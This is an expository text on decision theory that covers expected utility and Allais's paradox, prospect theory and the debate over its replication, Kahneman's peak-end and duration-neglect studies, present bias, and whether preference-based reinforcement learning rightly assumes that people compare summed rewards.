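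Suppose an application has a 50% chance of leading to the contract, a 20% chance of leading to the permanent post and a 30% chance of leading to nothing. Independence lets us replace the contract with the 70% gamble, because mixing two equally good things with the same other outcomes gives equally good gambles. The application then offers a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55 chance of the permanent post, and otherwise nothing. We can reduce any other application to a single chance of the permanent post in the same way, and the one with the highest chance is best. That chance is always the average utility of the application's outcomes, here 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

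None of the axioms is about averages. The average comes from the substitution, which independence allows, and the rules of probability. Without independence, the contract might be as good as a 70% chance when offered on its own but not when it is one possible result of an application, so we couldn't reduce the application to a single number.

The contract's utility of 0.7 records which gambles this person would accept. It need not measure how much they would enjoy the contract, as Bernoulli's utilities were supposed to. The theorem shows only that someone who obeys the axioms has some scale on which averaging is right. It doesn't show that we should average whatever rewards a designer writes down. Similarly, *Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1968) treats valuing a gamble at its average payment as a simplifying assumption that people should test in each case before relying on it.

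### How economists came to accept it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. They treated two equally good gambles as the same object, so replacing one with the other seemed to be a matter of notation. Several economists and mathematicians stated the condition explicitly around 1950, and in 1952 the French economist Edmond Malinvaud showed where it was implicit in the original axioms. Economists were already arguing about whether to accept the theorem before they agreed on what it assumed.

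Paul Samuelson, whose 1937 note had introduced the discounted sum, was one of the harshest critics of expected utility theory. Between mid-April and early May 1950, he wrote three papers attacking its axioms. The theory's early supporters included Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage at the University of Chicago and Jacob Marschak at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics. Moscati (2016) reconstructs the dispute in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*.

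Some of the arguments Samuelson met were poor. Friedman and Savage had noticed that the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, and concluded that the utility of money must rise more and more slowly over one range of wealth and faster and faster over another. Samuelson found this ridiculous and replied that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal," according to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's article.

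By 1952 Samuelson firmly supported expected utility. In an article that year, he argued that when a coin decides between two prizes, we receive only one of them, so the prize for tails gives us no reason to change which prize we want for heads. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should therefore also prefer "Rome if heads, stay at home if tails" to "Oslo if heads, stay at home if tails". The two gambles differ only if the coin lands heads, and then the first gives them the trip they prefer.

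Samuelson did not extend this argument to things a person consumes one after another. His remark about yesterday's wine comes from the same article.

Savage changed his reasons too, as Moscati shows from letters written between May and September 1950. His work with Friedman had used expected utility to explain what people do. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) instead offers axioms as a standard for checking one's own choices. It also extends the theory to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities. Moscati (2023) writes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that, with this extension, expected utility became the dominant economic model of individual decision-making.

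Expected utility faced more scrutiny than the discounted sum, which economists adopted with hardly any argument. A well-informed opponent rejected the bad arguments for expected utility and accepted it only when he was given a good one. But that argument was about how people should choose, and economists went on to use the theory to describe how people actually choose.

### Allais's tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It consists of two choices, which we can describe with 100 numbered lottery tickets. One ticket wins, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

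| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and 500 million is a far larger prize. If u is the utility of a prize, preferring A to B means that

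u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

and therefore that 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

and therefore that 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the utilities are. In the table, A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and C and D differ on the same tickets in the same way. Tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. By independence, these tickets should not affect either choice. Savage at first chose A and D himself, but later decided he had made a mistake. Allais considered the choices rational.

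One defence of these choices is that drawing ticket 1 feels much worse under B than under D, because someone who chose B gave up a certain fortune, while someone who chose D lost only a gamble they would probably have lost anyway. If we treat "nothing, after refusing a certain 100 million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility, the contradiction disappears. But this is the same kind of repair as adding yesterday's wine to the description of today, and if we use it freely, expected utility theory will fit any choices.

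The American economist Daniel Ellsberg raised a different problem in 1961, about probabilities that nobody knows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black. The second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins in either of those bets. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, so we have no weights for calculating an average.

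### Rabin's small bets

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that Bernoulli's curved utility, which was meant to explain why people are cautious about money, cannot explain caution about small sums. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110, and would do so at any level of wealth. If this person maximises the expected utility of wealth, and extra money never becomes more valuable as they get richer, they must also turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

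A simplified version of the argument shows why. Turning down the small bet means that the next \$110 would add no more utility than the last \$100 did. A dollar at the top of this \$210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for every further \$210. After fifty such steps, the person is only \$10,500 richer, but an extra dollar is worth less than 1% of what it was.

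If we count the value of a dollar today as 1, even an unlimited gain is worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310. Each \$210 of losses makes a dollar at least 1.1 times as valuable, so losing \$1,680 takes away at least 2,401 in value, more than any gain can make up for. Rabin's more exact calculation gets the same result for a loss of \$1,000.

Assuming that the caution disappears among the rich doesn't help much. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$105 whenever their wealth is below \$350,000, and we know nothing about what they would do above that. Rabin calculates that with \$340,000, this person must turn down an even chance of losing \$4,000 or gaining \$635,670.

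Rabin's result counts against averaging combined with Bernoulli's assumption that utility depends on total wealth. The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out in 2006 that the axioms don't require this assumption. Someone could attach utilities to gains and losses instead, and average those. The theorem would still hold, but the person's choice between the same final amounts of money might then depend on how much they thought they had started with.

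### What people chose

Psychologists began serious tests of utility theories around 1950. By 1968 Fishburn was reporting that most of the theories they had tested poorly predicted what many individuals chose. The experiments that made the greatest impression came a decade later. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) put hypothetical choices to students and university staff, mostly in Israel, where a typical family then had an income of about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

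They began with a smaller version of Allais's problem. One option was a certain 2,400 pounds. The other was a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of 72 people, 82% chose the certain 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Now 83% chose the 2,500. Other questions gave equally lopsided results:

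| Gamble | Alternative | People asked | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 95 | 20% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 95 | 65% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Losing 3,000 for certain | 95 | 92% |
| 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 5 for certain | 72 | 72% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | Losing 5 for certain | 72 | 17% |

The options in the second row are those in the first with their chances divided by four. By independence, anyone who prefers the certain 3,000 in the first row should prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second, but most people switched. In the other rows, people avoid risk when they might gain a large sum and accept it when they would otherwise lose one. When the chance of the gain or loss is tiny, they do the reverse.

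Two more questions tested whether people think about total wealth. In one, 70 people imagined that they had received 1,000 pounds, and chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Of these, 84% chose the certain 500. In the other, 68 people imagined that they had received 2,000 pounds, and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of these, 69% gambled. Counting the money already received, both questions offered a choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

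### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, changes both parts of the average. A value function, which applies to gains and losses, replaces the utility of wealth, and decision weights replace the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a value function that flattens out as gains or losses grow and is steeper for losses than for gains. They estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students. With the median estimates, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25x^0.88, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weight of a probability p is

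w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This function exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. For gains, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of about 0.91.

We can calculate the value of Rabin's bet, an even chance of gaining \$110 or losing \$100, under both theories. For someone with \$10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, taking the bet is as good as ending up with √(10,110 × 9,900), or about \$10,004.45, for certain. That is \$4.45 more than they have now, so they should accept the bet.

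In prospect theory, gaining \$110 has a value of 62.6 and losing \$100 has a value of −129.5. An even chance has a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. The bet's total value is 0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −32.5, so the person turns it down. They would accept only if the possible gain were at least about \$274. Because wealth doesn't enter the calculation, turning down small bets has none of the absurd consequences Rabin derived.

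The estimates from 1992 also reproduce both majority choices in the 1979 version of Allais's problem. If the value of 2,400 pounds is set to 1, the value of 2,500 is about 1.037. The later version of the theory weights the chance of getting at least a given amount. The gamble gives a 99% chance of at least 2,400, with a weight of 0.912, and a 33% chance of the extra 0.037, with a weight of 0.334. Its score is 0.912 + 0.334 × 0.037 = 0.924, which is less than the score of 1 for the certain 2,400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 scores 0.346, which is more than the 0.339 for the 34% chance of 2,400.

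The formula is far from a perfect fit, even for the students whose choices were used to estimate its parameters. Under the formula, a 5% chance of \$100 is worth about \$10 for certain, while the students' median valuation was \$14. Both are well above the average payment of \$5. Machine-learning researchers have since adapted prospect theory for training losses and designed other risk-sensitive objectives.

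The 1979 samples were small, and nobody won or lost any money. Kai Ruggeri and many colleagues repeated the study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and published it in 2020 as *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*. The results matched the originals on 94% of the questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts that the theory predicts appeared again, though some effects were weaker. People in many countries clearly answer such questions this way, and researchers now disagree mainly about why.

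### Gambles without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns depend on risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing \$25 and 10 containing nothing. In a lottery, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In what Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which is \$22.50 in this example. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at more or less than the average per box is making a mistake.

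In the main experiment, 184 participants recruited online valued twelve lotteries and the twelve matching mirrors. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did much the same with the mirrors, which involved no chance. The pattern of attitudes to gains and losses was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one kind of task tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea thinks a theory of risk preferences predicts that people will show the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants did so.

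Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour comes from the difficulty of valuing anything split into many parts. Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 had little effect. Among 113 students playing for five times as much money, the patterns were weaker, and in the mirrors they fell to 82% and 54% of their strength in the lotteries.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) soon criticised these results in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the questions that checked whether they understood the task. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the research-methods blog Data Colada that 21% of the participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of \$25 above a 90%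 chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

Confusion can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose people value gambles by picking amounts at random between \$0 and \$25. A 10% chance of \$25 is worth \$2.50 on average, and most of the range is above that, so they will usually overvalue it. A 90% chance is worth \$22.50, so they will usually undervalue it.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. When the mean is used, even participants who made no errors on the questions undervalue and overvalue mirrors in the way prospect theory describes, and about 75% of all departures from the correct value are in that direction. Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach participants the task, and that their error rate fell sharply as they went along. Simonsohn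 (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defends using the median.

The 75% figure doesn't settle the question, because random answers would produce a similar figure. For chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% of gaining \$25, someone picking points on the scale at random, each equally likely, would err in prospect theory's direction about 82% of the time. A minority of careless answers that all fall on the same side also shifts a mean more than a median. But the pattern in the means and the correlation between the two tasks both persist among the people who made no errors, so the critics' explanation works only if those people were still fairly careless.

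An experiment that asked people to choose between two options, instead of using a scale, would be more informative, because random answers would tend towards an even split. Two researchers have tried this, with conflicting results. Ferdinand Vieider found in 2023, as Oprea reports, that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. George Wu, another of the critics, found large differences in 2025. According to Data Colada, Wu's participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not when choosing between mirrors. But only about half of them took the 10% lottery, so the result is weaker than prospect theory would suggest. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) announced a further test of whether Oprea's method gives people a clear enough reason to report their true valuations.

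Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their value function on general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature, and expected similar effects outside gambling. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says he has not rejected the theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour whose cause was never clear.

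The cause matters when someone else chooses on a person's behalf. If people undervalue a 90% chance because they dislike risk, an adviser or a machine acting for them should respect that. If they undervalue it because they find it hard to combine 100 boxes into one number, the adviser or machine would serve them better by averaging for them. Oprea draws this conclusion for public policy. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky also thought departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Allais disagreed about his own example, because he thought people could understand all 100 tickets perfectly well and still have good reason to choose A and D.

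## Adding up experience: Kahneman's evidence on memory and time

Daniel Kahneman, whose work on gambles led to prospect theory, also studied how people judge experiences that last for some time, such as a film clip, a medical procedure or a minute with one hand in cold water. Their later judgements usually did not match the sum of what they had felt during the experience. Kahneman at first concluded that the sum was the right standard and that judgements from memory were mistaken, but he became less sure of this later in life.

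In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) returned to an old meaning of "utility". The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word to mean pleasure and pain, while most economists now use it to mean the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels while it lasts, and its level at one moment is called instant utility. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person later judges the episode to have been.

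The utility inferred from a person's choices can differ from the utility he experiences. In an example from the same paper, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

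### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people with normal memories make similar choices. They paid 32 male students \$10 each to put a hand in cold water. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C without telling him. Half the students did the short trial first. During both trials, each student turned a dial to show his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

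After 60 seconds, the average discomfort was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra half minute, which was still unpleasant. The students then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the remaining 11 students split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

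Most of the students also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Only 15 of them failed to notice that it had lasted longer. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

Kahneman and his co-authors call the choice a mistake. They doubt that a student who had been offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water. In other experiments, people who compared records of a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the one with less pain. The samples were small, but the effect also appeared with noise. People heard an unpleasant sound for ten seconds at 78 decibels, and then the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. More people chose to repeat the longer one.

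### The peak-end rule

Kahneman explained these choices with the peak-end rule, which predicts that people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. Suppose one episode has six moments of pain at level 8, and another has the same six followed by three at level 6.

| Rule | Six moments at 8 | The same six, then three at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 48 | 66 |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
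| Average of all moments | 8 | 7.3 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 7 |

The second episode contains all the pain of the first plus 18 points more, so it is worse when judged by the sum, even though someone who judges by the peak and the end finds it better.

Under the peak-end rule, an episode's length has no effect of its own, which Kahneman called duration neglect. In one of his studies with Barbara Fredrickson, people watched sixteen film clips, half pleasant (a coral reef) and half unpleasant (an amputation). Each clip came in two lengths, about 45 seconds and about two minutes. The average of peak and end correlated at 0.77 with people's later ratings of the pleasant clips and at 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for peak and end, the correlations between length and ratings were 0.06 and −0.02.

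The ordinary average of all the moments also falls, so it could explain the cold-water result just as the rule does. To tell the two explanations apart, we need episodes whose pain rises and falls in different ways.

### Colonoscopies

Colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, vary a great deal in length and pain. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked patients in Toronto to rate their pain every minute during the procedure, which lasted 23 minutes on average, and to judge the whole experience afterwards. The average of peak pain and pain at the end correlated 0.67 with the later judgement, while duration correlated only 0.03. Doctors who rated each patient's overall discomfort also ignored the length of the procedure.

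Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to change what 682 patients remembered in a randomised trial. For half of them, doctors let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This extra time was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Patients did not know which group they were in.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
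|---|---|---|
| Average pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain overall (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The difference in remembered discomfort is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that it changed what patients did is weaker. Chance could easily explain the difference between 48% and 53%. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors found, the extended procedure raised the odds of returning by 41%, but the plausible range ran from 2% to 96%.

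The trial is also better evidence about endings than about duration. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by average length gives about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one, so patients in the extended group did not report more total pain.

Average pain in the trial had a correlation of 0.56 with remembered discomfort, higher than the peak (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33) taken separately, so the trial also did not show that the peak and the end were especially important. The correlation with duration was 0.10. *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 174 samples in earlier studies, found a similar pattern. The peak-end average had a correlation of about 0.58 with later judgements, the average of all the moments did about as well, and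 duration had almost no effect.

Duration neglect is therefore better established than the peak-end formula, and it is enough to refute the sum as a description of these judgements. If pain stays constant, twenty minutes add up to twice as much as ten. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin acknowledge that the experiments have a narrow range. Most of the episodes were short, the participants had nothing to do but endure or enjoy them, and none mixed pleasure with pain.

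### Keeping the sum as a standard

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin use these results to show that people choose badly, which requires a standard for choosing well. They compare judging a past episode to speaking grammatically or making a logical deduction. People do all three every day and sometimes make mistakes, but their mistakes don't refute grammar or logic. The same data can therefore be evidence against the sum as a description of memory without being evidence against it as a norm.

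To defend the norm, they give axioms for the total utility of an episode. Let u(t) be the instant utility at time t, where 0 means the moment feels neither good nor bad.

1. Adding a neutral period to an episode does not change its total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total utility raises the total of the whole.

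Together with a continuity condition, these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment. The integral is a sum over continuous time. The function v is there because a pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as one rated 4. If one minute at 8 is exactly as bad as three minutes at 4, then v makes it three times as bad.

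A fourth axiom removes v. It requires that raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two episodes does not change their ranking. Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by ∫ u(t) dt, the plain sum of the ratings.

Axiom 3 is the separability condition from the theory of choice over time, applied to feelings instead of events. Axiom 1 rules out discounting. A minute of pain is as bad alone as it is with a neutral minute before or after it, so delaying the pain makes no difference. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's axioms concern episodes of limited length and imply a discount factor of exactly 1, whereas Koopmans's concern endless sequences and imply a factor below 1. They think a factor of 1 suits their subject, because someone who looks back over a whole episode has no "now" from which some parts are further away than others.

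Axioms 1 and 2 are enough to criticise the students who chose the long cold-water trial, without using the sum. By Axiom 1, adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial makes it neither better nor worse. By Axiom 2, making those seconds painful cannot make it better. The long trial is therefore no better than the short one. Judging a painful episode by its worst moment also satisfies both axioms, and makes the two trials equally bad if their worst moments match.

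The experiment therefore counts against using peak-end judgement as a standard, but it doesn't especially support adding. Axiom 1 also counts against the ordinary average. If six moments of pain at level 8 are followed by six neutral ones, both the average of all moments and the average of peak and end fall from 8 to 4. Hardly anyone would say that a neutral hour after an hour of agony makes the agony half as bad.

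### Objections to the axioms

If only the sum matters, order is irrelevant, so anyone who prefers the improving life in Velleman's comparison is mistaken. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin answer such objections by arguing that instant utility already includes the effects of earlier and expected events, such as relief, fatigue and dread.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds this reply unconvincing. In his example, John gets 6 units of utility from a football match and 7 from a beer afterwards. If he drinks the beer first, he gets 5 from the beer and −3 from running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2, so Mitrouchev concludes that order matters. But the axioms allow this, because John feels different things in the two cases. They require only that the same feelings have the same total in any order. Velleman's example is the stronger objection because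 it changes the order of the moments while keeping each one as good as before.

Mitrouchev also questions whether every moment should count equally. Someone might give more weight to an evening at home with the cat than to getting up for work. If the evening is more enjoyable, its instant utility should already be higher. To violate the axiom, this person would have to care more about the evening only because of when it happens. Mitrouchev discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument against this. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and argued that the day on which a pain occurs is no reason to care about it less.

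Another worry is where an episode ends. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility relevant. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asks when anyone could make that judgement. The ratings would have to cover everything the person feels, which during a colonoscopy includes fear, hope and curiosity as well as pain. The episode would also have to leave the rest of the person's life unchanged. Read couldn't think of any such episode, and provisionally concludes that there may be very few or none.

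This makes experienced utility hard to measure, but it is not an argument against adding it up. If an operation causes a year of nightmares, we can include that year in the sum. Another of Read's examples raises a more fundamental problem. Vincent van Gogh, at least in legend, had a miserable life and might still have preferred it to a pleasant, unremarkable one. If he would have been right, we can't determine how good his life was from any measure of how it felt.

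### Kahneman changes his mind

Kahneman came to share some of these doubts. In 2005 he and the economist Robert Sugden wrote that people might see life as a growing stock of good and bad memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. If so, the plan that gives the largest sum of happiness over time may not give the best stock of memories. In a 2018 interview with the newspaper *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman said he had gradually become convinced that people "want to be satisfied with their life", and that this mattered more to them than feeling happy from moment to moment. He still thought that the momentary happiness he had developed tools to measure was important, but said that "most people aren't interested in" it.

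Kahneman did not replace the sum with another formula. He later said the problem had left him baffled and he had moved on to other things.

Mitrouchev goes further, concluding that if remembered utility is what matters, and people's choices follow their memories, their choices may be a good guide to what is best for them, as economists assumed before Kahneman's experiments. But Kahneman's change of mind was about the story people tell of their whole lives, and half a minute in slightly warmer water is unlikely to feature in it. The people who compared the records side by side also rejected the longer pain, so in that experiment the choices people make from memory conflict with those they make when they can see all the facts.

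### Russell's defence of memory

Stuart Russell, the AI researcher and textbook author, offered another defence in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Someone who has a terrible experience may remember it, usually its worst part, for the rest of their life, and so suffer from the memory as well as the event. Russell suggests that judging an experience by its peak and end might be "perfectly rational" once we count the suffering caused by memory and expectation.

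We can extend the earlier calculation by supposing that each time someone recalls an episode, they suffer as much as its peak-end average. After n recollections, the total suffering is 48 + 8n for the six-moment episode and 66 + 7n for the nine-moment episode. The longer one is worse at first, equal after 18 recollections and better after that.

This argument defends peak-end judgement by adding up more moments, so it fits the theory it seems to oppose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin themselves count later slide shows and storytelling as part of the value of a safari. Read similarly distinguishes memory as a measure of the past, which may be inaccurate, from memory as a new experience, which itself feels good or bad. For example, the memory of a painful colonoscopy he had as a student still makes him double up in fear.

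The argument is plausible for traumatic events but not for the cold water, which few students can have recalled with pain 18 times. Kahneman and colleagues also believe that the students disliked one memory less, and were not accepting extra pain in return for a better memory. That does not by itself defeat Russell, who points out earlier in the interview that closing an eye when a finger comes towards it is rational even though nobody calculates the benefit. A habit of judging by the worst moment could likewise serve people well in general but mislead them in a laboratory.

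Researchers could test Russell's defence by randomly assigning people to a shorter or a longer version of an unpleasant procedure, with a milder ending in the longer one. For some months afterwards, they would message the participants at random times to ask whether they had just been thinking about the procedure and how that felt. The defence works if the milder ending prevents more distress later than the extra minutes cause. If people seldom think about the procedure, or remember it without distress, choosing the longer version remains a mistake. A second test could use sedatives that prevent memories. People who want to spare themselves bad memories should be less willing to accept a longer procedure with a milder ending if they know they will forget it. The 2003 trial could not test the defence because patients described their memories only once, soon after the procedure.

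Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain so that the patient later judges it less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. For colonoscopies, prolonging the pain might be justified regardless of the value of memories if a better memory brings patients back for their next examination, since this may save some of them from cancer.

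### Saving the best for last

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people about future experiences, whereas peak-end experiments concern past ones. Among students who preferred a French restaurant to a Greek one, about four in five wanted a free French dinner in one month rather than in two. When offered one dinner at each restaurant, more than half wanted the Greek dinner first and the French one a month later.

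Suppose someone who made both choices multiplies the value of a dinner by w₁ if it is in one month and by w₂ if it is in two. Wanting the single French dinner early means w₁ > w₂, but wanting it late when there are two dinners means w₂ > w₁. So no fixed weights, including those given by a constant discount factor, can explain both choices.

Another of their questions tests separability directly. Given a choice between two plans for five weekends, each with one French dinner and the other meals at home, nearly nine in ten people preferred to have the French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only about half preferred the third. If a plan's value were the sum of separate values for each weekend, the lobster dinner would add the same amount to both plans and wouldn't affect the choice. People apparently wanted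 to spread out their treats, so the value of a French dinner on the third weekend depended on what came two weeks later.

The 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues collects similar findings. Most people prefer a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical one with falling wages. In one study, participants compared two sequences of headaches with the same total pain, one that gradually eased and one that gradually got worse. Between 82% and 92% preferred the one that eased, whether the sequence lasted an hour or twenty years.

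A preference for rising wages is hard to justify financially. Someone who earns £30,000 this year and £20,000 next year can save £10,000 and have the rising pattern, plus interest. Some people may want the rising wage because they doubt that they would save. Headaches can't be saved for later as money can, so a preference for headaches that improve over time is a more serious challenge to adding. A defender of adding can still reply, as with Velleman's two lives, that hope makes the totals unequal, because people were choosing between imagined sequences and nobody measured how they would have felt.

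### Impatience and present bias

Frederick and colleagues report separate evidence on discounting, from a survey by the economist Richard Thaler. He asked people how much money they would need later to be as happy as with \$15 now. The median answers were \$20 in a month, \$50 in a year and \$100 in ten years. These amounts imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, but a constant discount factor requires the same rate for every delay.

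Economists often describe this pattern with one extra number, β (beta), which reduces the value of everything that is not immediate:

r₀ + β(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

If β is 1, this is the ordinary discounted sum. If β is below 1, the person has a present bias. This can produce the earlier change of mind, in which someone plans to wait an extra day for 11 units of pleasure instead of 10, but takes the 10 when the time comes. Suppose β is 0.82 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. In advance, β reduces both rewards by the same proportion, so the 11 looks better. On the day, β reduces only the 11, to 9.02, so the 10 looks better.

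Two meta-analyses disagree about how strong this bias is. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide an amount between an earlier and a later date. The average β was between about 0.95 and 0.97. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) included other methods and found an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results raised the figure for money to 0.87.

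In the example, the person's choice depends on which value of β is right. If β is 0.95, the 11 tomorrow is worth 10.45 today, so they wait and never change their mind. If β is 0.87, it is worth 9.57, so they take the 10. Money is also a poor test of impatience, because people who receive £10 today need not spend it today. This may be one reason the bias looks stronger for other rewards.

All of this is evidence against a constant discount factor, but not against adding up rewards, because someone with a present bias still maximises a weighted sum of them on any given day.

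### Do people judge an agent by its summed reward?

Machine-learning researchers have made their own assumption about how people judge episodes. In preference-based training, a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and says which is better. The program then looks for rewards that would explain the answers. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

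e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards in each clip and e is about 2.718. If clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. The formula allows for careless answers, but takes it for granted that people are trying to compare sums.

Knox and co-authors (2022) tested this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They taught people a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining many for reaching its destination. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the sum of rewards for every clip of the game and compare it with people's choices.

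The sum leaves out where a clip ends. Suppose a vehicle is six moves from its destination, each move has a reward of −1 and arriving has a reward of 50. In one clip it makes three moves towards the destination, and in another, three moves away. Both clips have a sum of −3, so on the standard assumption people should be indifferent between them. But most viewers would say the vehicle is driving well in the first clip and badly in the second.

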